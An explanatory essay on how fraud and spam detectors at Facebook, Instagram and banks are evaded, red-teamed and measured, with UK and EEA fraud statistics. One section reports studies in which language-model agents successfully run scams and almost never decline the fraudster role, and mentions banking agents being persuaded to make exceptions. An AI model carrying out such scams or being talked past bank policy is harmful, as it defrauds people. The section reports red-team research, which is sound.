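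A defence sometimes forces attackers to use a harder method. In 2011, spammers tricked Facebook users into pasting malicious code into their own browsers. An engineer reported that Facebook blocked this well enough that spammers switched to malicious browser extensions disguised as video software. The new method still evaded the defence, but victims now had to install a program, which the engineer considered much less convenient for the spammers.

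### Judging accounts by their connections

A fake account's owner can choose its age, photograph and number of friend requests, but not how many friend requests its real friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook detector that uses this difference. The detector takes data on the people, groups, devices and internet addresses connected to an account, and on what is connected to those, and calculates averages, percentiles and other summaries. This gives more than 20,000 features per account.

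By design, the detector does not use the account's own features. In an early experiment, a model relied so heavily on whether somebody had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who had. A spammer could also have easily evaded this feature by putting the web address in a picture.

Training had two stages because reliable labels were scarce. A neural network first learned from tens of millions of rough labels, which came mainly from simple rules and user reports. It reduced the 20,000 features to a few dozen. A second model then learned from 240,000 accounts that trained staff had labelled. Xu and colleagues tested the result on abusive accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks:

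| Detector | Chance of ranking an abusive account above a legitimate one | Recall when 95% of flagged accounts are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| The account's own behaviour | 81% | Never reached 95% |
| Connections, rough labels only | 89% | 22% |
| Connections, both kinds of label | 90% | 50% |

Half the accounts in this test were abusive. If the recall figures were calculated on that mix, the best detector wrongly flagged about 2.6 per cent of legitimate accounts. Where only 1 in 20 accounts is abusive, the same threshold would flag about as many legitimate accounts as abusive ones, so a live system needs a stricter threshold, which will lower recall.

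Results from the live site fit this. Over a month, at least 97 per cent of the accounts the detector flagged were abusive. Staff labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day and found that 3.8 per cent were abusive. Without the detector, the share would have been an estimated 5.2 per cent, a figure that adds back the accounts it caught and other systems missed. The detector therefore removed about 27 per cent of the abusive accounts that would otherwise have remained.

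This is among the best available measurements of a detector in use because it uses a random sample rather than the detector's own decisions. However, the estimate assumes that opponents would have created the same accounts without the detector. If they created extra accounts to replace the ones it removed, the true reduction was smaller.

Xu and colleagues saw no sign that attackers adapted during the month. Attackers had adapted to earlier Facebook detectors within hours, but the company had received no reports of this since it introduced the new one. The random sample was large enough to reveal a general failure, but not a small group that had learned to evade the detector. If that group owned 1 in 100 abusive accounts, it would own 0.04 per cent of all accounts, well within the sample's daily random variation of about 0.14 percentage points.

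New accounts are harder to classify because they have few connections to examine. The algorithm in *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) instead considers whom a new user sends friend requests to and how those people respond. It ranked fake accounts above real ones more than 90 per cent of the time, even for users who had sent only a few requests.

Waiting for responses to friend requests still gives fake accounts time to reach people. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) found that, among new fake accounts on Facebook that eventually befriended a real user, the median account sent 16 requests before a real person accepted. A detector that can judge an account from unanswered requests could often remove it before it makes its first real friend.

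Recent figures can't show whether connections are still as hard to fake. Facebook's parent company, Meta, acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth (Meta, 2026). It estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 per cent of daily active people on the site in the third quarter and about 5 per cent in the fourth. Meta warns in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that the number of accounts it acts on varies with attackers' unpredictable behaviour, and neither set of figures is broken down by detector.

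Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules and a change in how it measures abuse, with AI now helping to estimate how much prohibited content remains. If the enforcement and measurement systems miss the same kinds of abuse, the estimate will leave that abuse out, so people should still label a random sample of content.

### Hiding or delaying the response

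Attackers who immediately see what a detector blocks can test their next attempt against it. Facebook therefore hid some of its responses. For instance, suspected phishers could still see their own messages, but the intended victims could not.

DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, tested delay in a field experiment on Instagram. They studied businesses that sell followers and likes. Customers give the business their passwords, and it either uses their accounts to follow people and like their photos, hoping those people will do the same in return, or makes its customers follow and like each other. The researchers estimated that three of these services together earned more than $1 million a month.

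The researchers set a daily limit on activity from the networks that the services used. On networks that honest people also used, 99 per cent of ordinary accounts stayed below the limit. For six weeks, the researchers blocked any activity above the limit for one tenth of accounts. For another tenth, they allowed the extra follows but removed them a day later. They left a further tenth alone for comparison.

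When Instagram blocked follows, all the services reacted immediately by reducing their activity to just below the limit, and they kept testing it. None reacted when Instagram instead removed the follows a day later, although customers ended up with no more follows than under blocking.

A test on a tenth of accounts may be too small to make an opponent adapt. Xu and colleagues warn that a new defence can look good in such a trial and then do worse after full release. DeKoven and colleagues therefore repeated their test on 90 per cent of accounts, using delayed removal for about a week and then blocking. The services again reacted to the blocking but not to the delayed removal.

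Instagram then kept blocking likes and removing follows after a delay for several months. All the services eventually moved their likes to other networks that the block didn't cover. One service moved its follows back to a network where Instagram was still removing them after a delay, presumably because it hadn't noticed the removals. But visible blocking also worked against another service, which could no longer deliver and stopped taking payments.

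Delay slows each round of testing. An opponent who needs ten tests, each depending on the last, can finish in ten minutes if each answer takes a minute, but needs ten days if each takes a day. He can save time by testing all 1,024 combinations of ten changes at once, but that requires 1,024 accounts. At eight cents each, verification codes for those accounts would cost only about $82, so delay protects much better when accounts are expensive.

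Delaying the response suits unwanted follows because they do little harm in a day. It suits phishing and payment fraud much less, since a victim can lose a password or money within minutes. In those cases, an operator can stop the harm immediately and delay only what the opponent sees, as Facebook did with phishing messages.

### Removing all of an opponent's accounts

An operator who removes accounts one at a time lets the opponent test the defence repeatedly while losing few accounts. An opponent who loses three of 1,000 accounts can compare them with the survivors and change whatever the three had in common. If the operator removes all 1,000 at once, the opponent has no survivors to compare and must buy new accounts before trying again.

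In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) showed how to find such a stock by buying from its sellers. They monitored 27 sellers of Twitter accounts, who had apparently registered 10 to 20 per cent of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam during the months the sellers were active. Over ten months, the researchers bought more than 120,000 accounts for about $5,000, or roughly four cents each. Twitter then suspended more than 95 per cent of the suspect accounts, according to SC Magazine.

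Krebs on Security (2013) reported that Twitter had previously suspended accounts created for sale generally only after somebody used them for spam. By then the seller has been paid and the spammer has sent his messages. If the platform suspends the accounts before they are sold, the seller bears the loss and his customers have reason to distrust him.

Opponents can still start again after an operator removes their accounts, so the operator has to keep looking for the same people. Meta removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets belonging to a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself on Meta's platforms, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

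Removing everything connected with an opponent is also wrong when the accounts belong to real people. Instagram could identify every customer of the popularity services, but DeKoven and colleagues decided against blocking these customers because they also used their accounts normally. For the same reason, Facebook deletes fake accounts but returns hijacked ones to their owners.

### Honest people caught by mistake

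Users whose messages silently disappear can't appeal, because they don't know it happened. Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of its enforcement at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so around 1 action in 12 was wrong. These figures cover all kinds of enforcement, including actions against individual posts, and Meta does not hide most of it from users.

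Attackers can also turn a detector against honest people. Kayser-Bril's *The Insta-mafia* describes groups of teenagers who use false reports to harass Instagram users and take over their accounts. One Dutch teenager who was regularly reported lost an account with over 20,000 followers in November 2020. Victims like her need an explanation and a way to appeal more than most users do.

Operators reply that they can offer an appeal without revealing how the detector works. At Facebook, people can complete a check or ask for a human review if the connection-based detector flags their account. The reviewers' decisions also provide labels for training. In 2011, the company explained to users who had pasted malicious code how the attacker had tricked them. Such an explanation helps the victim and tells the attacker little he doesn't already know.

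DeKoven and colleagues reported only a handful of complaints from legitimate users during their experiment, and they manually corrected the false positives they found. But a user may never notice that someone he followed yesterday has vanished from his list, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that hidden responses harm few people. Reviewing a random sample of hidden responses would be a better test. Operators should also tell anyone who loses something important, such as access to an account.

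Features that are hard for attackers to fake can also burden honest users. Requiring photo identification excludes people without documents, and a detector that examines connections may flag someone whose friends' accounts are mostly fake. In interviews published by the Integrity Institute, experts acknowledge that verification may cause legitimate users some inconvenience, though it can greatly reduce account theft.

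The usual reply is that an honest person has to meet a requirement only once, while an opponent has to meet it for every account. This is fair when the requirement takes a minute, but less so when some people can't meet it at all. Operators can also limit stricter requirements to cases where the risk is higher. BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts* reports that Meta wanted verified advertisers to supply 90 per cent of its advertising income by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent, and would exempt low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

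Xu and colleagues removed age, gender and country from their detector. Attackers often give fake accounts a young age, so the model might otherwise learn to associate youth with fake accounts. They found no group for which the detector performed significantly worse, but warned that this could change after retraining. The detector is also hard to interpret, so staff may be unable to tell wrongly flagged users why they were flagged.

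### When the secret gets out

A hidden response stops being useful once an employee reveals it to offenders. Offenders look for insiders, as the forum posts about credit agencies and cheque-cashing software showed. Publication has the same effect. Since DeKoven and colleagues published their results, any popularity service can read that Instagram removed follows after a day and check whether the follows it sells are removed on the same schedule.

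Facebook's engineers have published much of their detector's general design, including the kinds of connections it examines, but have kept the trained models private. Xu and colleagues argue that the detector resists evasion because opponents don't control the real people around their accounts, and learning how the detector works doesn't change that. Opponents can evade a delay or a hidden limit more easily once they learn about it, so an operator who uses one should have a replacement ready before then.

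## What do operators learn by attacking their own detectors?

Operators who attack their own detectors learn which frauds would get through today and how much an opponent would need to know to send them. They also learn things about a model that they can't learn from an ordinary accuracy test. In one experiment, two models caught about the same share of ordinary fraud, but a learning attacker got 28 per cent of payments past one and 97 per cent past the other. It is much less certain that such attacks resemble what real opponents will do.

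### How a red-team exercise works

A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system on its operator's behalf to find its weaknesses. The operator first decides what the imagined opponent wants and knows. For example, the red team might have to obtain €1,000 worth of goods in a week with ten stolen cards, knowing how shops generally screen payments but nothing about the operator's model. This is more useful than a loose goal such as "get a payment approved", which the team could meet with a one-euro payment that no thief would bother to make.

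The red team then attacks a copy of the detector, or a part of the live system where it can't harm anyone, such as a set of test accounts. It records every attempt. Suppose 60 of 400 attempts pass, and 45 of those depend on the same weakness. The operator repairs that weakness with a new feature, a rule or extra training examples, and the red team repeats all 400 attempts along with attacks from earlier exercises. Repeating the old attacks shows whether the repair has reopened a gap that an earlier one closed. The operator must also test the repaired detector on legitimate payments, because a detector that blocked everything would stop all 400 attacks too.

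Different testing methods find different weaknesses. A human red team may notice that the help desk is easier to fool than the model. An automated search can make thousands of attempts, but it changes only the features its designers selected. Simulated users, which are programs that act as offenders and victims, help when the harm depends on how people interact. Some companies also pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Outsiders bring ideas the staff might never have had, although someone who finds a very profitable gap may earn more by exploiting it.

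Researchers were attacking spam filters by 2005, when Lowd and Meek searched for messages that would pass filters trained on Hotmail mail. An engineer on Facebook's anti-spam team wrote that an important part of the job in 2011 was to predict attacks nobody had seen yet and plan for them.

### A test on real Facebook users

Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, in *The Socialbot Network* (2011), tested Facebook from outside. They ran 102 fake accounts for eight weeks, using software that posted messages and sent friend requests as a person might. The bots first approached random users and then friends of the people who had accepted:

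| People the bots approached | Requests | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of new friends | 3,517 | 1,921 | 54.6% |

The acceptance rate rose to as much as 80 per cent as the number of mutual friends grew. Boshmaf and colleagues report 3,055 acceptances from 8,570 requests, or 36 per cent, but the acceptances from the two phases add up to only 2,897. The bots also received 331 friend requests from other people, which may explain the difference.

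Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 bots, and only after users had reported them as spam. All 20 posed as women, although nearly half the bots posed as men. In a pilot study, Facebook had blocked 93 per cent of 15 simpler bots, which posted nothing and didn't start out as each other's friends. Boshmaf and colleagues credit the lower block rate to the later bots' posts and friendships, which made them look more like real users. They also used the pilot to choose a slow rate of requests, which may have helped too.

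The bots acquired trusted connections within weeks, which weakened Stein and colleagues' argument that fake accounts spread little because they lack such connections. Strangers' responses also offered a possible remedy, because four out of five did not accept the bots' requests. Nine years later, the detector in *Friend or Faux* used this kind of response.

Outside testers learn less from an attack than the operator could. The researchers saw no sign that Facebook had detected the campaign, but they could see only which accounts it blocked. Facebook hid some of its responses from attackers, and only its staff could have checked the bots' scores.

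The experiment also deceived thousands of people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers could read the email addresses of 2.4 per cent of the eventual friends before the bots befriended them, and 71.8 per cent afterwards. People who never accepted a request also lost privacy. Among more than a million friends of friends, the share with a visible birth date rose from 4.5 to 53.8 per cent.

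The university's ethics board approved the study. The researchers encrypted and anonymised the data, then deleted them after the analysis. They created the accounts by hand to avoid paying a business to get past bot checks. They argued that only realistic experiments can reliably show whether an attack is feasible. That is a good argument for measuring how readily people accept strangers, which no simulation could have shown in 2011, but a weaker one for collecting so much personal information, since a small sample would have shown how much became visible. The researchers don't mention asking Facebook's permission or telling the users afterwards.

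### Scammers on a copy of Facebook

Facebook later built a way to run such attacks without real victims. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe WW, a simulation in which bots use Facebook's own code but can't reach its users. The software that handles messages and friend requests between real users also handles those between bots.

In one use, a bot plays a scammer and is rewarded for finding suitable targets. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. Other bots play the targets and follow fixed rules. A layer between the bots and the site controls what each bot can see and do. Engineers can use this layer to test a restriction, such as a limit on how many strangers an account can look up, without rewriting Facebook. A search program tries many versions of a restriction and looks for those that hinder the scammer most while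 hardly affecting ordinary users.

Operators can use this approach to find defences that don't require a detector. If the site hides likely victims from strangers, scammers find fewer of them, even if the site can't tell which strangers are scammers. Ahlgren and colleagues also describe bots that try to collect as much data as possible from each other, which tests for the harm the socialbots did to real people.

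The bots call Facebook's internal software directly instead of sending ordinary web traffic, so their attacks lack some of the evidence that a live detector can use, such as browser type. A more serious limit is that simulated victims behave only as their programmers expect. Ahlgren and colleagues list realistic imitation of bad actors and their targets as an unsolved problem. They also want the scammers and the defences to adapt to each other, because a defence built against one known attack may work only for a short time.

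In July 2020, Facebook (2020) described WW as still research-only, and gave the example of bots that try to buy guns or drugs on the site. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins*, a later paper, describes WW as deployed. Ahlgren and colleagues did not publish the details of how they impede scammers because doing so would help real scammers. Neither they nor Facebook's announcement gave figures for how much abuse the simulation had prevented, so outsiders can assess its design but not its results.

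### Attacks on bank fraud detectors

Published tests on payments began later than those on spam. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool that disguised frauds as a customer's normal behaviour, tried it on data from one of Italy's largest banks, and found the attacks feasible. They wrote that researchers had tested almost none of the existing fraud detectors in depth against opponents who try to evade them.

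In a second study, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues attacked six detectors, including one that the bank used. The simulated attacker trained a substitute detector on bank data and sent only the fraudulent transfers that the substitute classified as legitimate. He could choose the amount and time of each transfer, and he had seen about a month of the victim's own transfers, for example through malware on the victim's device.

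The customers' transfers were real, but the researchers had to invent the frauds with help from banking experts. Each detector flagged the 1 per cent of transfers it ranked as most suspicious, because the bank had enough staff to inspect about that many. The table shows results for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector and had only an older dataset from the same bank. The ranges cover three strategies, from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000.

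| Detector | Recall on ordinary fraud | Attacker's transfers that passed | Victims for whom the detector caught the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Boosted trees | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| The bank's system | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

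The first two detectors both combine many decision trees, and their recall on ordinary fraud differed by less than 3 percentage points. Under attack, the boosted trees missed 17 to 25 percentage points more fraud than the other detector. An operator who compared only their recall on ordinary fraud would have expected hardly any difference. The bank's own system did badly even on ordinary fraud, partly because the researchers couldn't tune it as they had tuned the others.

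Extra knowledge helped the attacker little until he had an exact copy of the detector. When he also knew which features the bank calculated, 85 to 93 per cent of his transfers passed the neural network, compared with 85 to 89 per cent before. Against some detectors he did worse with extra information, and the lowest success rate in the study was 45 per cent, although the abstract gives 60. With an exact copy of the detector, he evaded it every time, but against the random forest he could send only 31 to 39 per cent of the transfers he had intended, compared with 50 to 70 per cent when he knew nothing about the detector. A bank should therefore guard the trained model most closely, and worry less if somebody learns which features it uses.

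Carminati and colleagues think this attack would be hard to carry out in practice, because banks guard their data and the attacker risks being caught and prosecuted. The random forest, for instance, flagged at least one transfer from most victims' accounts, which would give investigators a lead.

### An attacker who learns from refusals

A thief with a list of stolen card numbers doesn't have the bank's data or the victims' payment histories. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a more realistic attacker, who knows roughly how fraud detectors build their features but doesn't know the model and can't see the past payments of the card or the shop. He has no practice data, so he learns only from whether each fraudulent payment goes through.

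The attacker is a reinforcement-learning program that gets a reward of 1 for a payment that passes and 0 for a blocked one. The table gives its average success in two of the settings. With the simulated payments, the attacker could not see or control the features based on customers' and shops' histories. With the real payments, made by European cardholders in 2013, it controlled only a quarter of the features and could see another quarter.

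| Payments and detector | Recall on ordinary fraud | Success over first 300 frauds | Over first 1,000 | Over first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 82% | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated, neural network | 81% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real, random forest | 91% | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real, neural network | 90% | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The early results matter most in practice. Against the random forest on simulated payments, 228 of the first 300 attempts failed, and a thief who lost a card with each failure would probably give up long before the 4,000th attempt. Against the neural network, only 60 of the first 300 failed.

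The attacker's success against the random forest over the first 300 frauds rose from 46 to 76 per cent when he controlled half the features of the real payments. The dataset's publishers had transformed most of the features beyond recognition, so the researchers chose at random which features the attacker controlled. A real thief controls particular features, such as the amount, and those may be more or less useful to him than a random selection.

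Random forests resisted attack better than neural networks in both this study and the bank study, although their ordinary recall was at most 10 points higher. The agreement makes the finding more credible, but the bank study's neural network was small, and Lunghi and colleagues simplified their detectors and made half of all payments fraudulent. Operators therefore have reason to run the same test on their own models, but not to replace them all with random forests.

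### What retraining would change

Neither study retrained the detector after the attack, so their success rates don't show how long an attack would keep working. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that banks retrain and may therefore be better protected than the tests suggest. Lunghi and colleagues think retraining may often come too late to stop a fast attack, though the attack could stop working once the model is updated. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) observes that most published attacks target static systems, even though many real systems process a constant stream of new data.

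An operator can measure the effect of retraining on discovered attacks in two steps. Suppose an automated search finds 400 fraudulent payments that pass. The operator adds 200 of them to the training data, and the new model catches 190 of the other 200. This shows that the model has learned to recognise that kind of attack and hasn't just memorised examples. The operator then runs the search again from the beginning against the new model. If the search used to succeed half the time after 300 attempts and now needs 5,000, retraining has made the attack much harder. If it needs 350, retraining has closed one gap, but another can be found almost as easily.

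Invented frauds can also crowd out real ones in training. If an operator confirms 300 real frauds a month and adds 2,000 from a red team, the model will learn about fraud mostly from the red team's cases. Operators can limit this problem by giving the invented cases less weight and by checking the new model's recall on real fraud separately.

### Language models as fraudsters

Language models can try to talk a victim into sending money, which programs that adjust amounts and times can't do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) simulated 10 fraudster agents among 100 ordinary ones, all run by language models. The fraudsters tried to make as much money as possible, and the researchers tracked the private conversations in which the fraud succeeded.

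*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) covers a whole scam, from public posts that attract victims to private conversations and the final transfer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, two strong models of early 2025, between 60 and 64 per cent of conversations ended in fraud. More capable models generally committed fraud more successfully. Even the most cautious model refused to play the criminal only 0.3 per cent of the time, which makes such models useful to red teams but also a worrying tool for real fraudsters.

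A high success rate per conversation can still mean few victims. If fraudsters succeed in six of ten conversations, the rate is 60 per cent, but they may have defrauded only six people out of 100. Both studies therefore also measure the share of the population that loses money. Neither measure shows whether a scam would get past a fraud detector. The victims were language models too, and in the 10-against-100 simulation they all ran on the same model, so a trick that works on that model works on the whole population. Real people differ far more, and some have been cheated before.

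In 2026, researchers also began to test AI systems that do a bank's work. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents, which must follow a bank's policies, against fraudsters who adapt. A customer-service agent can be worth attacking even if the bank's payment detector is excellent, because a fraudster may be able to persuade the agent to make an exception.

### Do red teams find what real fraudsters find?

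Critics of red-teaming object that a red team finds only the attacks its members can imagine, whereas real opponents discover which attacks are profitable. The payment experiments can't settle this, because none compared its attacks with frauds that real criminals committed against the same detector. They do offer some indirect evidence that partly supports the critics.

The attackers in research studies are probably more sophisticated than most thieves. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's past behaviour when they first used a new stolen card. Carminati's attackers studied that behaviour closely. A bank that prepared only for careful imitation could neglect the cruder frauds that make up most of its losses.

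Red teams can also measure the wrong thing. When Carminati's attacker knew nothing about the bank's own system, 95 per cent of his €2,500 transfers passed, compared with 75 per cent of his €15,000 transfers. But the small transfers earned him €2.1 million and the large ones €11.7 million, from the same number of planned frauds. A red team that reported only success rates would tell the bank to fix the less profitable attack first. Scoring attacks by what they would earn, minus the cost of lost cards and accounts, is closer to how a real opponent reasons.

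A red team's goal matters as much as its score. In early 2011, a website for Russian brides was creating fake Facebook profiles to advertise itself. The anti-spam team could already shut down such accounts before they sent any friend requests. The new accounts sent none and instead commented on public threads and waited for people to send them requests. A red team told to get friend requests past the detector would have missed this method, but one told to make friends by any means might have found it. The 331 friend requests that the socialbots received were a clue that the method could work.

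Tests of a single detector miss attacks that avoid it entirely. When airlines improved their card checks, ticket fraudsters also began using stolen loyalty points and travel agencies' passwords. A red team could have anticipated this only if the airline had asked it to obtain a ticket without paying and let it choose the method.

An operator could test the objection directly by keeping a dated list of the methods its red team finds. If fraudsters use 30 new methods in a year and the red team had already found six of them, it anticipated 20 per cent. That figure would be too low if it counted only successful frauds, because a method stops producing them once the operator fixes the weakness it exploits. The operator should therefore also count blocked attempts to use such methods. If fraudsters try ten of these and fail, the red team anticipated 16 of 40 methods, or 40 per cent.

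## Has constant adaptation kept fraud and spam down?

In Britain, card fraud has fallen as a share of spending over the past decade, but the total amount stolen through fraud has not. Fraudsters now steal less by using other people's cards and accounts, and more by persuading people to send them money. Detectors contributed to the fall in card fraud, but so did chips, login checks and rules about who bears a loss, and the published statistics rarely separate their effects.

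### What the totals show

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts British fraud losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4 per cent more than in 2024. The trade body compiles the report from its member banks' records. The report classes fraud as unauthorised if somebody else makes the payment from the victim's card or account, and as authorised if a fraudster tricks the victim into making it.

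| Losses, £ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | 783.8 | 730.4 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised fraud | 420.7 | 583.2 | 484.0 | 576.4 |
| Total | 1,204.6 | 1,313.6 | 1,228.2 | 1,279.8 |
| Authorised losses returned to victims | 174.7 | 257.7 | 271.7 | 354.3 |

These losses are gross, so they include money that banks later recovered or refunded. Between 2020 and 2025, unauthorised losses fell by 10 per cent and authorised losses rose by 37 per cent. Unauthorised cases rose by 31 per cent to 3.8 million, so the average loss per case fell. A case is one card or account that lost money, so someone with two stolen cards counts twice and a blocked attempt doesn't count.

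People also spend much more by card than they used to. UK Finance's ratio of card fraud to card turnover fell from 0.084 in 2016 to 0.057 in 2025. If these figures are percentages, fraudsters took 8.4 pence of every £100 spent in 2016 and 5.7 pence in 2025. Card losses fell by only 4 per cent, from £618 million to £595 million, so nearly all of the improvement comes from a rise in spending of roughly 42 per cent. The lower ratio is a success for the defenders only if fraud would otherwise have grown with spending. It might not have, because thieves don't get more stolen cards when people start buying coffee by card.

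The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, put fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. It called the rate stable at around 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments. Because that figure is rounded to one digit, the rate could have risen by the full 20 per cent without changing it.

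The rate is also low partly because the total value of payments is so large. Losses of €4.2 billion at that rate imply about €210 trillion of payments, and large transfers between companies add far more to that total than to the risk of fraud. In the first half of 2023, fraud made up 0.031 per cent of the value of card payments and 0.001 per cent of the value of credit transfers, according to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*. Yet fraudsters took more through transfers in 2024, about €2.2 billion compared with €1.3 billion through cards, according to the EBA and ECB.

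British banks also report how much fraud they stop. In 2025 they prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70 per cent of the value attempted. For cards alone, the share rose from 61 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2025. This is the closest of these measures to a detector's recall, but repeated attempts can inflate it. If a thief who wants £100 worth of goods tries four stolen cards and the bank blocks the first three, the bank records £300 prevented and £100 lost. That is a prevention rate of 75 per cent, even though the thief got the goods. Blocked payments from honest customers can also inflate the rate, unless the bank can identify them, for example by using a holdout.

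### Chip cards and the move online

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so anyone who copies it can make a working card. A chip computes a new code for each payment from a secret key that a thief can't easily extract, so copying the data from one payment doesn't produce a working card. But online shoppers only type in their card details, so the chip doesn't stop a thief from using stolen details online.

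| British-issued cards | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £4.7m | −87% |
| Counterfeit card cases | 108,597 | 18,477 | −83% |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £423.5m | −2% |
| Remote purchase cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 | +122% |

UK Finance credits chips for the decline in counterfeit card fraud that began in 2008, as Britain and then other countries adopted them. This causal claim is unusually well supported for one about a national statistic. Chips block one specific method of fraud, that method declined, and criminals typically use the remaining counterfeit cards in countries that still accept the magnetic stripe. A general improvement in detectors wouldn't explain that geographical pattern.

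It is harder to show that chips caused the growth in remote fraud, meaning fraud on purchases made online, by phone or by post. Chips gave fraudsters good reason to switch, and fraud moved from shops to the internet after banks introduced them. But honest customers were moving online in the same years, which would have attracted fraudsters anyway. The figures since 2016 don't show a simple transfer either. Remote losses rose to £506 million in 2018, fell to £361 million in 2023 and then rose again, while counterfeit losses fell or stayed flat in nearly every year. To measure properly how much fraud chips pushed online, a researcher would need to compare online fraud per pound of online spending in countries that adopted chips at different times.

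The average value of a remote fraud fell from £300 to £132 over the decade. UK Finance attributes this to stronger authentication, such as the one-time passcodes banks send to customers' phones. Criminals trick people into reading out these codes, then use them to approve a purchase or add the stolen card to a digital wallet.

For many electronic payments, the law in the EEA requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on a phone. The EBA and ECB conclude that this requirement, called strong customer authentication, still works against the frauds it was designed for. They report that card fraud rates were 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the requirement doesn't apply.

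That ratio does not isolate the effect of authentication, because payments abroad differ in many other ways and because displacement raises the ratio. Suppose people spend equal amounts inside and outside the EEA, with 50 frauds in each place, and authentication then drives 30 frauds from inside to outside. The fraud rate outside is now four times the rate inside (80 frauds against 20), although the total is still 100. Any comparison between protected and unprotected payments therefore needs to include total losses.

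### When customers send the money themselves

Banks call a transfer that a fraudster persuades somebody to make "authorised push payment" (APP) fraud. In one type of APP scam, the victim means to pay a real supplier, solicitor or tax office, but the fraudster substitutes his own account. In the other, the victim pays the intended person, but the goods, investment, romance or prize is fake. British losses from the first type fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025, while losses from the second type rose from £201 million to £437 million over the same period.

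A detector trained on unauthorised payments handles these scams badly because it has learned to spot signs that someone other than the account holder is making the payment. Suppose 1 in 10,000 transfers is fraudulent, and a new device multiplies the odds of fraud by 20, an unfamiliar location by 5 and a new payee by 4. When a thief triggers all three, the odds rise to 400 in 10,000, or about 4 per cent. A deceived customer also pays a new payee, which multiplies the odds by 4, but they use their own phone at home, and the familiar device and location each halve the odds. The result is 1 in 10,000, the same as for an ordinary transfer.

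Some features even make fraud look legitimate. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, and UK Finance says that criminals usually start with small amounts. By the time the victim sends a large sum, the payee is no longer new, so a detector that treats familiar payees as safe will rate payments as less risky as the scam progresses.

Labels also arrive late. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites 594 investment scams handled by a company that represents victims. These cases suggest that people may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Until they do, the payment counts as legitimate in the training data.

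Authentication doesn't help, because the customer passes every check. A tool that compares the payee's name with the name on the account can expose a redirected payment, but not a fake investment company that has an account in its own name. Victims who trust the payee are also likely to ignore the bank's warnings. Detection has to rely on other evidence, such as signs that someone is manipulating the customer, or a receiving account that takes money from many strangers and immediately passes it on.

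Much of the evidence is also held outside the bank. According to victims' reports, 66 per cent of British cases start from online sources such as social media, though these cases account for only 32 per cent of losses. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts.

### Did the British refund rule reduce scams?

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for a domestic APP scam, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before then, receiving firms generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for fraudsters among their own customers. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it.

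Frontier Economics found that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was about 21 per cent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

This seems to contradict the 19 per cent rise that UK Finance reported for 2025 because the two organisations measure different things. UK Finance includes business accounts and payments abroad, and dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim. Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid, and compares only scams that victims reported within six months. Its figures therefore leave out most long-running investment scams. UK Finance's total for 2025 includes some scams that began before the rule existed.

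Investment scams account for nearly all the growth in APP losses in UK Finance's own series. Total losses rose from £460 million in 2023 to £576 million in 2025. Without investment scams, they rose from £352 million to £355 million. In response to the evaluation, UK Finance said that transaction dates alone give an incomplete picture. That is fair, because nobody can yet say whether investment scams have fallen since the rule began.

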